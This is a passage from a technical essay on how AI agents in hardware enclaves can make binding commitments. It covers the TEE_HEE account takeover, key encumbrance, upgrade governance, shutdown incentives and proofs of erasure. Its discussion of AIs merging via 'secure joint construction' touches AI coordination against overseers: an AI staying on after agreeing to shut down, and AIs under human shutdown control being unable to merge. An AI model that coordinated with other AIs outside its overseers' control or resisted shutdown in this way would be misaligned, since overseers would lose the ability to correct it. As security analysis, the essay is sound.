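| A parallel copy runs with other instructions | Closed if the copy has to make its own key |
| Firm A restores an old state | Open if the saved state includes the key |
| Firm A replaces the code or the keys later | Open if the code can pass the key on |
| Firm A shuts the agent down | Open |

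An ephemeral key, which the agent never saves to disk, also prevents undetected rollback, because a restarted agent has a new key and the buyers can see the change.

The key closes the first two routes only for acts that require a signature. A blockchain network rejects any transfer without the right signature. No network does this for dataset licences, so firm C depends on other buyers, and on a court if there is a dispute, to treat unsigned licences as worthless. A key helps much less in the dataset swap, because firm A can cheat by sending junk or nothing at all, and neither requires a signature.

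### The TEE_HEE experiment

Whoever holds an account can change its password, which locks out everyone who knew the old one. A program in an enclave can therefore take over an existing account even though, as with an imported key, somebody knew the password before the enclave started. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research group Flashbots, used this method to give an agent they called TEE_HEE control of an account on X, formerly Twitter.

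Other accounts on X already presented themselves as AI agents, but the people who ran them had the passwords and could write or delete posts at any time. Nous Research argues that a developer's promise to forget a password is impossible to verify. The TEE_HEE program therefore took the account away from its developers:

1. The developers gave the enclave the address and password of an email account at Cock.li, a provider that allows accounts without recovery options. The program confirmed that this account had none, generated a new password and replaced the old one.
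2. Using a browser inside the enclave, the program logged in to X and changed that password as well. It then made the captured email account the contact address, so that the developers couldn't ask X for a password reset.
3. It removed the phone number and all connected apps and ended every open session, since each would have given the developers another way in.
4. It obtained an access token for reading, posting and sending direct messages, and then posted every 30 minutes.

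The agent also had an Ethereum wallet, which was much simpler to set up because the program could generate the wallet's key inside the enclave.

The access token alone would not have given the program exclusive control. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an earlier Teleport experiment in which volunteers let an enclave post one tweet from their accounts but could withdraw that permission at any time on X's settings page.

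An X account has no public key to put in a quote, so the program used the account's name and requested the quote immediately after resetting the password. According to Nous Research, the measured code could produce a quote with this name only after it had taken over the account. The quote was therefore evidence of something the program had done, as well as of the code it had loaded. It also contained a hash of the virtual machine's image and startup parameters, information about the hardware's configuration, and a chain of signatures leading back to Intel. But the quote would have looked the same if someone had regained the account a day later.

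Outsiders also had trouble checking the measurement. Phala, the company behind the framework that ran the virtual machine, explains why in *TEE Meme Coin Community*. The measurement included a hash of a configuration file that named the program but also contained API keys and other secrets, so the developers could not publish the file. Phala offered a zero-knowledge proof that a file with this hash named the right program, but the proof left the other settings hidden. Phala also acknowledged that outsiders could not yet reproduce the machine's base image bit for bit.

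### What TEE_HEE's developers could still do

The developers locked themselves out for only seven days after launch. The program would then print the account's credentials to a debug log, so that a human administrator could recover the account or move it to a new agent. A timer like this would ruin the licence sale, because firm A could sign a second licence with the genuine key after the seven days. It would do little harm to a deal that both sides complete within that time.

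*TEE-Hardened Autonomous Agent Wallet with Simplicity Pre-Execution*, a 2026 proposal for an agent that holds bitcoin, gives control to human administrators about 24 hours after the enclave fails. That protects an honest owner from losing the money. But if firm A's staff were the administrators, they might be able to switch the agent off, wait a day and take the funds.

TEE_HEE's developers could also switch it off. The agent ran on one machine, and Nous Research states that they could "pull the power plug".

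The agent's main loop, database and accounts were inside the enclave, but its text came from language models outside, which it reached through a service called OpenRouter. Nous Research and Teleport's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, the project's code repository, lists this dependence as a limitation. OpenRouter, or a company running a model behind it, could have changed what the agent posted without knowing any of its passwords. So exclusive control of the account didn't establish who determined what the agent posted.

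### What happened after the launch

TEE_HEE went live on the afternoon of 29 October, California time. Deep Tide TechFlow's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024) reports that its first post gave its wallet address. The developers announced the project within an hour, and 34 minutes later someone created a cryptocurrency token called $TEE. The token's market value approached $50 million within six hours of its launch, then fell to about $20 million.

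Nous Research stated that the experiment had no affiliation with any token. Phala overstated what attestation can prove when it added that anyone could use the attestation data to verify that the agent and the token had no link. The attested code could show that the agent had not created the token, but an attestation doesn't cover what people do from other wallets.

The account's later history is less certain. *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, an anonymous post promoting a rival token, says that X suspended the account after someone reported it, blocking access for six days. The post argues that the seven-day timer made such a suspension worse, because the agent could do nothing until the timer ran out and any rescue would need a human. It does not say whether the program released the credentials on schedule.

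### Renting out a key

TEE_HEE's developers wanted to prove that they had given up control. A person can also give up control of a key for money. *Complete Knowledge*, by Kelkar, Babel and colleagues, describes a voter, Alice, who generates her voting key inside an enclave that will sign only ballots for Bob. Alice can then sell a briber, Mallory, an enforceable promise that if she votes, she will vote for Bob. Cryptographers use the term key encumbrance for this arrangement, in which an enclave holds a key and lets its owner use it only under certain conditions.

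Alice's promise is a real commitment because Mallory can verify the restriction and Alice can't remove it without breaking the hardware. But it is narrow, since Alice may still use the same key for other purposes, such as spending her cryptocurrency. And because Alice can take the enclave offline, Mallory knows only that she will vote for Bob or not vote at all. Kelkar and colleagues suggest that a network of enclaves could help, presumably because Alice could not switch off all of them.

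Austgen and colleagues built Liquefaction, a wallet platform that uses encumbrance to let people rent out, share or pool the assets at a blockchain address. Suppose an owner rents out an address's voting rights for a week. If the owner kept a usable copy of the key, they could vote before the renter did, sell the asset during the rental, or rent the same rights to someone else. The renter is paying for exclusive control, so Liquefaction allows each asset only one controller at a time.

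Limiting current access is not quite enough, because a signature can still be used after the access that produced it ends. A renter might sign a transfer during the week and submit it after the rental ends, so a rental system also has to handle messages signed in advance. The same problem could arise in the licence sale if firm A's agent had signed a blank licence before firm C inspected it. Austgen and colleagues also discuss a fallback that releases keys, which would permanently end exclusive control of them.

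### Complete knowledge

An election system needs to prevent deals like the one between Alice and Mallory. Asking voters to prove they know their keys doesn't work, because Alice and her enclave can pass the test together even though Alice can't use the key as she likes. Kelkar and colleagues propose a stronger requirement, complete knowledge, which means that someone has a key and can sign anything with it.

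The paper describes two ways to prove that someone has the whole key. In one, the prover generates the key inside an enclave program, or gives the key to one, and the program reveals the key to its user on request and attests that it has done so. In the other, the prover has to solve a computational puzzle within a time limit, using a Bitcoin mining chip. These chips accept only unencrypted input, so a prover who watches the data going into the chip can, with high probability, recover the whole key. In either case, Alice can vote as she likes, so Mallory has no reason to pay her.

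It is awkward to require every voter to have mining chips. In *SPoCK*, D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak (2026) reduce the work by making the prover compute hashes one after another, which is especially slow for a group that holds the key in pieces. Honest users might then need only standard hardware. A variant that requires a lot of memory offers better protection against keys held in enclaves.

A proof of complete knowledge would worry firm C, since it would show that firm A could sign a second licence at any time. The absence of such a proof would not reassure firm C, because firm A could have a copy of the key without disclosing it. A system that required complete knowledge from every participant would exclude agents with exclusive keys as well as vote sellers.

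### Evidence attached to each output

Firm A could attach evidence to each thing its agent produces instead of giving the agent a lasting key. Jin and colleagues' guardrail system does this by creating a fresh quote for each response. A user can check the quote in about five milliseconds. An agent with an exclusive key needs a quote only at the beginning and can then use ordinary signatures.

The methods differ most in how they treat copies. A user who wants an answer screened by a guardrail doesn't care which instance screened it, so the operator can run many instances and restart them freely. In the licence sale, that freedom is the problem, because two instances of firm A's agent could each accept an offer and attach a valid quote.

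*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a wallet that could accept a payment request if the agent supplies a valid quote for approved code, or if the agent's enclave key is on an approved list. If firm A ran ten instances of the approved code, all ten could supply valid quotes, but only those with listed keys could pass the second check. If firm A could add keys to the list, it could get the other instances approved too.

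If firm A changes the code, a fresh quote immediately shows the buyer a different measurement, whereas a signature looks the same whichever program holds the key. Firm C could ask for both an acceptance signed with the agent's key and a fresh quote covering the key and the acceptance. It would then know which program had signed and which identity it had used.

Neither method covers a language model that someone else runs. Jin and colleagues' agents, like TEE_HEE, sent their queries to outside services. The measured code specifies which services the agent calls and can check their certificates to confirm that they are genuine, but the user still has to decide whether to trust those services.

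### A second key for the same principal

These constructions don't limit firm A to one key. It could start a second selling agent with its own exclusive key, and show firm B the first agent and firm C the second. Each agent would sell exactly one licence, and each buyer would have a valid signature under the key firm A showed it.

Kelkar and colleagues describe key-coupling, a method for proving that one person holds two keys. The person proves complete knowledge of both keys joined together. With an ordinary proof of knowledge, two people could cooperate to pass without sharing their keys with each other. One proposed use is to let owners of digital artworks move them between their own addresses without paying the artist a resale royalty, while buyers who pretend to be the same person would still have to pay. But key-coupling works only for keys that someone chooses to disclose. Firm A has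 no reason to disclose the second key, and it cannot prove that it lacks a third.

A public register of attested agents might not help, because Firm A's two agents could both have accurate entries in it. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, describes a system of this kind called CrossGuard, which uses a blockchain to record the enclave each agent's identity belongs to.

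A better approach is to give one key sole control of the asset at stake. A blockchain asset is held at one address, and firm A's other keys cannot move it. For the dataset, buyers would need a register that lists one valid selling key per dataset and that firm A cannot change alone. Something would also have to stop firm A from listing the same data again under another name.

### The platform behind the account

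An account is weaker than a key because the company that runs the service can always override the account's user. TEE_HEE's program locked out its developers, but X could still suspend the account and could presumably have reset the password or given the account to someone else. Whoever ran Cock.li's mail server might have been able to intercept a password-reset message. Nous Research considered running an email server inside the enclave, which would have removed the dependence on Cock.li but not on X.

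Platforms do suspend AI agents' accounts. In October 2025, X suspended Bankr, an AI agent that trades cryptocurrency for its users, and restored it within hours, according to The Block's *Bankr bot resumes activity on X after suspension sparks crypto community backlash* (2025). Bankr was still suspended on Telegram at the time of the report.

Nous Research mentions a simpler arrangement, in which the agent signs each message with its private key and readers treat only signed messages as the agent's. X could still hide those messages, but neither X nor the developers could forge one. *Setting Your Pet Brick Free* similarly proposes that an agent write its messages to the Ethereum blockchain and that an ordinary account forward them to X. If X suspends the account, anyone can open another and continue forwarding.

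The platform's power over the account matters to a commitment mostly when the principal can influence the platform. Firm C might accept the risk that X suspends a selling agent at random. It should worry more if firm A could call customer support, prove that it opened the account, and get the account back.

### Hardware that has to resist its owner

Firm A has a reason to steal the selling key, and if it owns the machine, it can open the case and attack the hardware for as long as it likes. *AI Identity* describes enclaves as protecting code even from the hardware's owner, and the attested instance has sole control of the key only if that protection holds.

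A buyer could not tell from the signature on a second dataset licence that it was made with a stolen key. The bitcoin wallet proposal acknowledges that the Bitcoin network does not enforce the agent's spending rules. Anyone who extracted the key could therefore sign payments that broke those rules, and the network would accept them. Kelkar and colleagues point out that broken hardware can also produce fake attestations, so firm A could make a key on a laptop and present a fake quote as evidence that an enclave had generated it. Kelkar and colleagues add that researchers have found a number of serious vulnerabilities in Intel's SGX, which later patches fixed.

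Firm A could run the agent on a rented machine instead. According to the wallet proposal, an attacker could extract the key from Amazon's enclaves only by compromising the enclaves' physical security or Amazon's key management service. Firm C would then have to trust Amazon, which is probably easier than trusting firm A, since Amazon gains nothing from a second licence.

The risk also depends on how much the key protects. Suppose extracting it would cost firm A €200,000. One extra licence at €55,000 would not cover that, but four would. Firm A pays for the attack once and can profit from every sale afterwards, so a buyer who considers only its own contract will underestimate firm A's incentive to extract the key. Firm C is safer with a key used to sell only one dataset than with one used to sign everything firm A sells.

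## Upgrades, recovery and shutdown after the attestation

In another version of the licence sale, the agent has sold nothing yet. Firm C agrees to buy the exclusive licence for €55,000, paying €5,000 at once and the rest on the day the agent signs. Firm C has checked the attestation quote and the source code, and knows that only the attested agent holds the key that makes a licence valid. Then firm D offers €70,000. If firm A can get the key into a program that will sign for firm D, it collects €75,000 instead of €55,000.

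Firm A may be able to end the restriction without breaking into the enclave. Software needs updates and machines fail, so most systems include a legitimate process for moving keys from old code to new, and whoever controls that process can use it to end the restriction.

### Who can open the sealed key

An agent that must survive a restart seals its key to disk, and its code has to specify which programs may unseal it. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) describes the two choices that Intel's SGX offers. Sealing to the exact program lets only instances of that program on the same machine read the data. Sealing to the developer, meaning whoever signed the program before release, also lets later versions signed by the same developer read it.

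Suppose firm A is the developer and the agent uses the second option. Firm A writes version 2, adds a line that exports the key, signs the program and starts it on the same machine. Version 2 can then open version 1's file. This would fail with the first option, because changing one byte of the program changes the sealing key.

SGX lets a developer give each release a security version number. A program can request sealing keys for its own number or lower ones, but not higher ones. This stops old, faulty software from reading new data. Firm C instead needs to stop new software from reading old data.

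The permissive option is also easier to choose by accident, because Intel's simplified sealing function seals to the developer by default (Intel, 2016). Firm C should look for the sealing call in the source code to find out which option the agent uses.

If a key is sealed to the exact program, even an honest repair makes the key inaccessible. Anati and colleagues recommend this sealing for data that nobody should use after a vulnerability becomes known, such as a login credential that the provider can replace. A selling key that every buyer recognises is harder to replace.

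Third, the old version could hand over the key itself, on conditions written into its measured code. It might require both firm A and firm C to sign the new version's measurement. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests having both parties approve each new version before it receives the key, but leaves this for future work. To prevent two versions from working at once, *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) requires that an update end with only one enclave active, either the new one or the old one.

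### dstack and its approved lists

Both SGX options tie the key to one machine. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) presents a framework that removes this tie. A separate key service, running in its own enclaves, derives each application's keys and gives them to any instance whose measurement is on an approved list. The list is in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect. dstack's developers say that OpenRouter and NEAR AI use it in production.

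If firm A wanted to upgrade its agent under a contract that requires several approvals, the process would run like this:

1. Firm A publishes the new version and submits its hash to the contract.
2. The designated approvers sign on the blockchain.
3. Once enough of them have signed, the contract adds the hash to the list.
4. A machine starts the new version and sends the key service a quote.
5. The key service checks the quote, finds the hash on the list and releases the keys.

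A version that is not on the list can start, but it gets no keys and so can't sign a licence. For firm C this is an improvement on sealing to the developer, which would let firm A upgrade the agent without anyone noticing. Zhou and colleagues explicitly treat developers and administrators as possible adversaries.

However, whoever controls the list controls the commitment. According to Phala's *Understanding Onchain KMS*, the contract's first owner is the wallet that created it, which here would be firm A's. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* describes multiple approvers and a waiting period as optional additions. Without them, a single administrator can change the list with immediate effect. Firm C could see the change afterwards, but that would be little help if firm D already had the licence.

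Lit Protocol's *Upgrade governance* describes a live deployment in which two of four signers must approve each new version, with no waiting period. Lit Protocol states that no employee, and no single party, can push code alone. This is good protection against a rogue employee but much less against Lit as a company, because the same page calls the signers' shared wallet "Lit-controlled". Old versions also stay on the list of approved versions until the signers remove them, and Lit can return to one without a new vote. A counterpart has to read every version on the list as well as the one now running.

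Firm C could ask for seats among the approvers. If an upgrade needs k signatures out of n, blocking it takes n − k + 1 seats. Phala suggests requiring four of six, with signers from at least two organisations, so firm C would need three seats. If firm A held the other three, neither firm could change the agent without the other's approval.

Even that may not be enough, because the key service's contract can change as well as the list. Phala's *Deploy On-chain KMS Smart Contracts* sets up this contract in an upgradeable form, and an upgraded contract might apply different rules. On Phala's hosted service, Phala also runs this shared contract, which includes the list of approved operating systems. In Lit's case, two of three Phala signers control it.

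dstack also gives up the idea that one instance holds the key. Zhou and colleagues want an application to run on many machines, so that nobody can silence it by attacking one, and they give it the same signing identity on all of them. The key that encrypts the disk, by contrast, depends on the individual instance. For the licence sale this is an awkward combination. Two instances of firm A's agent could have separate sales records, both empty, and the same valid signature. The contract does have a list of permitted machines, but its owner can add to that list or switch the check off. A one-sale rule would need a record outside the instances that each of them must update before signing.

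### Public logs of permitted software

Some operators let outsiders see software changes but not vote on them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurement matches a release in a public log can read it. Apple can add releases to the log but cannot remove one without detection. If Apple ran unlisted software, users' devices would not send it any requests.

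Apple promises to list future versions in the log and publish them. It also says that user data must never be available to its staff, but the log does not enforce this promise for later releases. Apple signs the code, and no outsider can veto a new entry. If a future release stored users' requests, devices could accept it as soon as it was in the log. Researchers might then catch the change by inspecting the software image, which Apple promises to publish within 90 days of logging it, or once the relevant updates are available if that is sooner. The design therefore prevents secret software and makes harmful software detectable, but possibly after users' data has been exposed.

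The system has already changed considerably within those rules. The original description specified Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the company would also run new workloads on Google Cloud. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core requirements, including public verification, have not changed. A user who had approved of the 2024 design because of its hardware could not hold Apple to that hardware.

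WhatsApp's AI features use a similar check. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) says that the user's device compares the server's measurements with a ledger kept by a third party, which NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) identifies as Cloudflare. Having an outside party keep the ledger makes it harder for Meta to tamper with it, but Cloudflare doesn't decide what Meta may add. Trail of Bits' security review, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, notes that ledger entries did not expire, so devices could keep accepting an old version long after someone finds a fault in it. The review also rates outsiders' inability to reproduce the software images as a high-severity problem.

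A log protects people who can still refuse. A phone that has not yet sent its message loses nothing by rejecting a server. If an unfamiliar version appeared, firm C could withhold its remaining €50,000, but firm A would already have the €5,000.

### How much notice is enough

A waiting period turns publicity into a restriction, for a limited time. Let T be the number of days between the moment firm A publicly queues a change and the moment it takes effect. Let t be the number of days until the agent must perform, counted from firm C's last look at the queue before it pays. In the worst case firm A queues a change just after firm C has looked, and the new code takes over on day T. Firm C can be sure that the attested code is still in force on day t only if

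t < T.

With a notice period of seven days, the two possible signing dates come out differently:

| | Signing on day 5 | Signing on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest day a new version can take over | 7 | 7 |
| Margin | 2 days | −3 days |
| Covered by the notice period | Yes | No |

If the sale is on the later date, day 10, firm A has until day 3 to queue a version that will sign for firm D. Firm C will see the queued version and keep its €50,000, but it can't stop the upgrade. Firm C would do better to check the queue on day 4 and pay its €5,000 then if the queue is empty. Only six days would remain before the sale, which is less than the notice period, so a version queued after the check couldn't take effect in time.

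The calculation assumes an empty queue. If a change has already waited *a* days, firm C has only *T* − *a* days of cover. A change that firm A queued three days ago leaves four days, so even signing on day 5 is unprotected. Phala's procedure also lets anyone carry out an approved change once the delay has passed, so a change can sit ready for use, leaving C with no cover. C also has no cover against any older version that is still on the list.

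Firm A might also try to shorten T. In Phala's system, a change to the delay takes effect only after the current delay has passed. Cutting it from seven days to one hour would take seven days, and a new version would need another hour after that. If firm A could change the delay at once, T would give no protection. Where firm A can reach the key by several routes, such as the list, the contract's own code and the operating system, the shortest delay among them determines T.

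The notice periods in use are short by this measure. Phala recommends 24 to 72 hours for production systems, which would not cover either signing date, and Lit's deployment gives no notice (T = 0).

### When switching off is the breach

Attestation can prove what a machine is running, but it can't make anyone keep it running. A notice period applies to new code, so firm A can switch off a machine without giving notice. *Security model*, a dstack document, lists shutdown by the cloud provider or host operator among the system's remaining risks.

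Switching the agent off breaks its promise to sign for firm C on day 5. Firm A profits from this only if it can recover the key. If the key disappears with the agent, firm A keeps €5,000 but loses firm C's other €50,000 and has nothing valid to sell to firm D. If firm A can recover the key, it can sell to firm D and collect €75,000. A recovery feature like TEE_HEE's seven-day release therefore makes the shutdown profitable. So does dstack's key service if firm A controls the list, because firm A can stop the old version, wait for the notice period to end and start a new one with the same key.

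Firm A can benefit from refusing even without recovery. It might discover that firm C is a competitor and prefer that nobody have the licence. On its own SGX machine, firm A could make this permanent by changing an owner-controlled value that Anati and colleagues mention. This would change every key available to software on that machine, making the agent's sealed file unreadable.

In general, firm A will leave the agent running only if it expects to gain at least as much from performance as from the agent staying silent. Firm C can try to change what firm A gains from silence, or ensure that firm A's silence has no effect.

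A third party or a smart contract can hold the €5,000 in escrow and return it if no licence appears by the deadline. This protects firm C's money, but firm A can still shut down the agent, recover the key and take €70,000 from firm D instead of €55,000 from firm C. Putting the licence itself in escrow is better. The agent signs it on the first day, and the escrow releases it when firm C pays the balance, so the agent no longer has to be running on day 5 or day 10. If firm C has to deposit the €50,000 as well, ten days' interest at 8% a year costs it about €110. Firm C also has to ask the same questions about upgrades to the escrow, which has its own operator or code. Firm A could also still sign another licence with a recovered key.

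Some promised work can't go into escrow because it doesn't exist yet, such as a report on data that arrives next week. The firms can instead agree that if nothing arrives by the deadline, firm C by default gets its money back plus compensation from a sum that firm A has set aside. In this example the compensation has to be at least €15,000, the extra amount that firm D offers. Honest sellers also have to pay it when their machines fail. With a 2% chance of an innocent outage, €15,000 in compensation costs firm A an average of €300 per deal. The compensation also gives firm C a reason to cause an outage.

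The last remedy is to have other people run replicas. *Security model* advises spreading instances across regions and providers. That helps if a provider fails, but firm A can cancel ten rented machines as easily as one, so somebody else has to hold the accounts. Two replicas would cost only about $92 for ten days at the $0.192 an hour that Jin and colleagues paid for their enclave host. The bigger drawback is that more instances hold the selling key, so they need a shared sales record. Replicas also can't supply anything that firm A withholds, such as next week's data.

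### Irrevocable code and the need for repairs

A developer could give up upgrades altogether. Phala's *Multisig Governance* warns that developers who transfer a contract to an owner that cannot sign will permanently lose the ability to update the application. The warning is meant to prevent typing errors, but firm C might ask for such a transfer as a condition of sale. The transfer would make T infinite for the application's own list, though Phala would still govern the underlying key service.

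Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, build the restriction into the machine instead. Organisations that want to compute on shared data first agree on a manifest, which names the participants, the programs, the permitted data flows and the outputs. The manifest becomes part of the attested state, and nobody can change it while that virtual machine exists. The paper contrasts this with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, which offer "no definite guarantee about future behavior" because participants or administrators can vote to change the rules. The 2cVM restriction ends with the virtual machine. That is enough for a joint computation that starts and finishes on one machine, but it would not bind a seller whose key outlives the virtual machine.

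The case against irrevocable code is that it will have faults. Trail of Bits' review of the WhatsApp system found two high-severity ways to attack its virtual machines from outside, one through environment variables and one through configuration tables that a malicious host supplies. If Meta could not have changed that code, devices would have kept accepting valid quotes from a vulnerable program. Firm A's agent might have a similar fault, and firm A is well placed to find it first because it wrote the agent. If the code were permanent, it could then release the key to firm A, the party it was supposed to restrain.

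Zhou and colleagues point out that an SGX machine whose root key has leaked is permanently vulnerable, even after a patch. The agent would have to move to another machine, but a key sealed to the old machine can't move with it.

Long notice periods have the same drawback in a milder form. Phala's delay also applies to emergency removals, and nobody can skip it. With T at seven days, the key service would keep giving keys for a week to a version with a known fault. A different contract could delay additions but let removals take effect at once. Whoever could remove a version could then prevent the agent from restarting, so firm A should not have that power alone.

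Shared control over updates avoids some of these problems but raises others, which proposals for treaties on AI chips have examined. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes chips with a built-in processor that enforces agreed rules and accepts updates only when k of n parties approve. It notes that an update can also change how the chip accepts later updates, so a party that consents to one may be giving up its veto over the next. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that every approving state sign each update, and that updates expire after perhaps three months so that nobody can stay on old rules. It also considers fallback arrangements in case an update expires before the states agree on a replacement, so that no single state can threaten the whole system by withholding its signature.

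Firms A and C would face the same problem with three seats each. If the agent had a serious fault, the firm that needed the repair less could demand payment for its signature. The two firms could also agree to change the code in a way that harms someone else, for instance by weakening a promise to an earlier buyer, who would therefore want a veto too.

Short promises make this easier. For a licence due on day 5, the firms can freeze the agent for a week and repair it afterwards, with little time for a fault to appear. A promise not to sell again for five years would need a five-year freeze, which would be unwise for a program that includes a language model. If a small signing program is separate from the model, the firms could freeze only that program and let firm A upgrade the rest. Its few hundred lines would be easier to check than a whole agent, but if the check misses a fault, the only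 remedy is to abandon the key and persuade every buyer to recognise a new one.

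## What the principal can still do with other copies and resources

Even a faultless frozen signing program would govern only the acts that need its signature. Suppose an escrow completes the dataset swap by releasing both files at noon. Firm A has also promised not to use firm B's data to train a product that competes with firm B's own. That rule is in the agent's measured code, so the agent will refuse any request to start such a training run. But firm A now has the file, and a few engineers with computers can train on it without the agent.

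An act is inside the attested channel if it takes effect only when the attested program performs it. Signing a valid licence is inside, because buyers ignore licences without the program's signature. Training a model, attacking a rival's network and opening a competing business are outside. To rely on a promise about acts outside the channel, firm B needs to know what other copies and resources firm A has and how firm A uses them.

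### Secure joint construction

The most thorough solution is to leave the principal with no other copies or resources. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) compares two AIs that want to cooperate with two companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Companies that merge avoid some of that bargaining and enforcement, but have to supervise managers whose interests differ from the owners'. Two AIs could avoid the supervision too, by building a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each would only need to check the new AI during its construction, and Dai expected this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

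In later discussion on the forum LessWrong, Dai called the technique "secure joint construction". It has four steps:

1. The two AIs bargain until they agree on a program for the new system.
2. They build the system from scratch in a place that both can watch, and each checks that it runs the agreed program.
3. They transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both of them shut down.

The idea grew out of Tim Freeman's narrower proposal for how an AI could prove its source code to a stranger. The AI builds a replacement while the stranger watches, gives the replacement all its resources, and shuts down. The stranger then knows which code controls those resources. If the stranger also gives its resources to the replacement and shuts down, the two have merged. Dai therefore argued that proving one's source code and merging need the same mechanism, and conjectured that they make the same agreements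 possible.

Participants in the discussion worked out the mathematics for a simple merging game, in which each player submits a joint plan and a fallback move. If the plans match, the joint machine carries out the plan. Otherwise, each player makes its fallback move. In the dataset swap, both firms can submit "both send the real file", with sending junk as the fallback, which supports cooperation just as Tennenholtz's text-matching program does. If players can randomise, this game and the game of programs that read each other support the same average payoffs.

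A merged machine can flip a coin itself, but separate programs need a trick to randomise jointly. Suppose two firms want a fair coin to decide who gets the better half of a deal. Each firm can put a 0 or a 1 in its program, and the coin lands heads if the sum is even. A firm that chooses its number at random knows that the other can't bias the result, unless the other sees the number before choosing its own.

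Dai also sketched a version in which the transfer is a separate choice. A trusted service builds one machine for each distinct program the players submit. Each player then decides whether to hand its resources to its machine, which from then on makes that player's moves. If both firms submit a program that cooperates only when every player has transferred its resources, a firm that keeps its resources earns at most 1.

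Attestation makes step 2 easier. Two firms that have read the same source code can launch it in an enclave and check the quote, without having to watch a building site. But the quote doesn't cover steps 3 and 4, which are what restrict the old AIs. In Dai's model, the machine can detect whether a player has transferred its resources. A real machine could detect what it had received, but that would not show what the player had kept.

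### Who goes first, and who is watching

One objection in the discussion was that whoever transfers first might find that the other side has kept everything. Dai proposed writing the new program so that, if B fails to transfer, it acts exactly as A would have. A would then lose nothing by going first. A gradual transfer would also limit the damage, though some assets, such as a privilege granted by a third party, can't be divided.

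Another participant worried that an AI might break the agreement by staying on when the other shut down. This matters much less if step 3 has worked, because an AI that has given away its computers, money and access has little left to cheat with. The risk therefore depends on whether the transfer was complete.

The discussion was less convincing on that question. Someone has to observe that the transfer has happened and is irrevocable, and one commenter pointed out that this means trusting everyone who owes some allegiance to either side. For firm A, that would include its staff, its subsidiaries and perhaps a friendly supplier with a spare server. A participant with business experience reported that almost every deal involved some cheating, and that the method was new each time. Someone replied that AIs could devise a very secure merging process. That may be true, but nobody described how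 the process would find a resource that one side had never mentioned.

*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later post on the same forum, argues that an AI whose successors humans can shut down or change could probably not merge with one that lacks this feature. The AI can't transfer its overseers' control because that control doesn't belong to it. Firm A might similarly have a parent company that can overrule it but never signed anything.

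### How large a share is enough

Firm B may not need a complete transfer. Suppose firm A puts a share s of its resources under the attested program and keeps the rest. Breaking the promise with the rest gains it 10(1 − s). The program then withholds what firm A would have earned from the share inside, so firm A forfeits 4s. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

4s ≥ 10(1 − s), or s ≥ 5/7,

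which is about 71%. At s = 1/2, cheating gains 5 and costs 2, so firm A cheats. The figures 10 and 4 are purely illustrative. With a gain of g and a loss of *l* in their place, the threshold is g/(g + *l*).

The loss also depends on somebody noticing the cheating. If firm B has only a 50% chance of finding out, firm A expects to lose 2s, and the threshold rises to 5/6.

A harder problem is that s is a fraction of everything firm A has, including what it hasn't declared. Suppose firm A places €80 million under the program and declares another €20 million outside it, so that s appears to be 80%. The condition s ≥ 5/7 requires the resources outside to be at most two-fifths of those inside, which here is €32 million. If firm A has more than €12 million that it hasn't declared, the promise fails. Firm B may be able to check the €80 million exactly, but whether the promise holds also depends on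 the undeclared money, which appears in no quote or account firm B has seen.

The calculation also assumes that cheating with fewer resources gains less. That is reasonable for a price war or for training a very large model, but wrong for leaking a file, which needs one laptop. If firm A could gain the full 10 with any remainder, however small, no share would be enough, because it never forfeits more than 4.

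### Proofs of erasure

Firm A could try to prove that it has deleted firm B's file. Computer scientists have a technique for something close to this. Perito and Tsudik (2010) were concerned with small embedded devices, such as those in transport systems, which might contain malicious or leftover code. Their proof of secure erasure fills the device's memory so that nothing old can remain:

1. The verifier sends the device as much random data as its writable memory can hold.
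2. The device stores the data over everything it had before. A small read-only program, which nobody can alter, runs the procedure.
3. The device sends the data back, or returns a keyed hash of it.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device that still has all of it has no room for anything else. If the device returns a hash, the key must arrive after the data, or the device could hash the data as it came in and store none of it. After a successful proof, the owner can install fresh code on a clean device. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) also mentions a use for devices that change owners.

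The procedure scales badly, since filling a server's 100 terabytes of storage over a link of 10 gigabits per second would take about 22 hours. The verifier must also know how much memory the server has, because an extra drive could still hold the old data.

A device can trivially defeat most memory-erasure protocols by getting another machine to compute the proof, as Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) explain in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. Designers therefore usually assume that the device has no outside help while the protocol runs. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), which surveys the field, calls this isolation cumbersome to enforce when devices communicate wirelessly.

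Bursuc and colleagues developed three protocols and proved them secure even when the device has outside conspirators. A verifier can exclude distant helpers by timing the answers to a series of quick challenges. A signal travels at most 300 metres in a microsecond, so if the verifier stands next to the device and gets an answer within a microsecond, no helper more than 150 metres away can have supplied it.

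A proof of erasure shows whether a device has erased its memory, but not what happened to the data earlier. Firm A can copy firm B's file to a portable drive on Monday and pass a flawless erasure test on its server on Tuesday. Proofs of erasure are more useful for step 4 of secure joint construction, where each AI needs evidence that the other is no longer on a particular machine. They can't reveal a machine the verifier doesn't know about.

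### Undeclared computers

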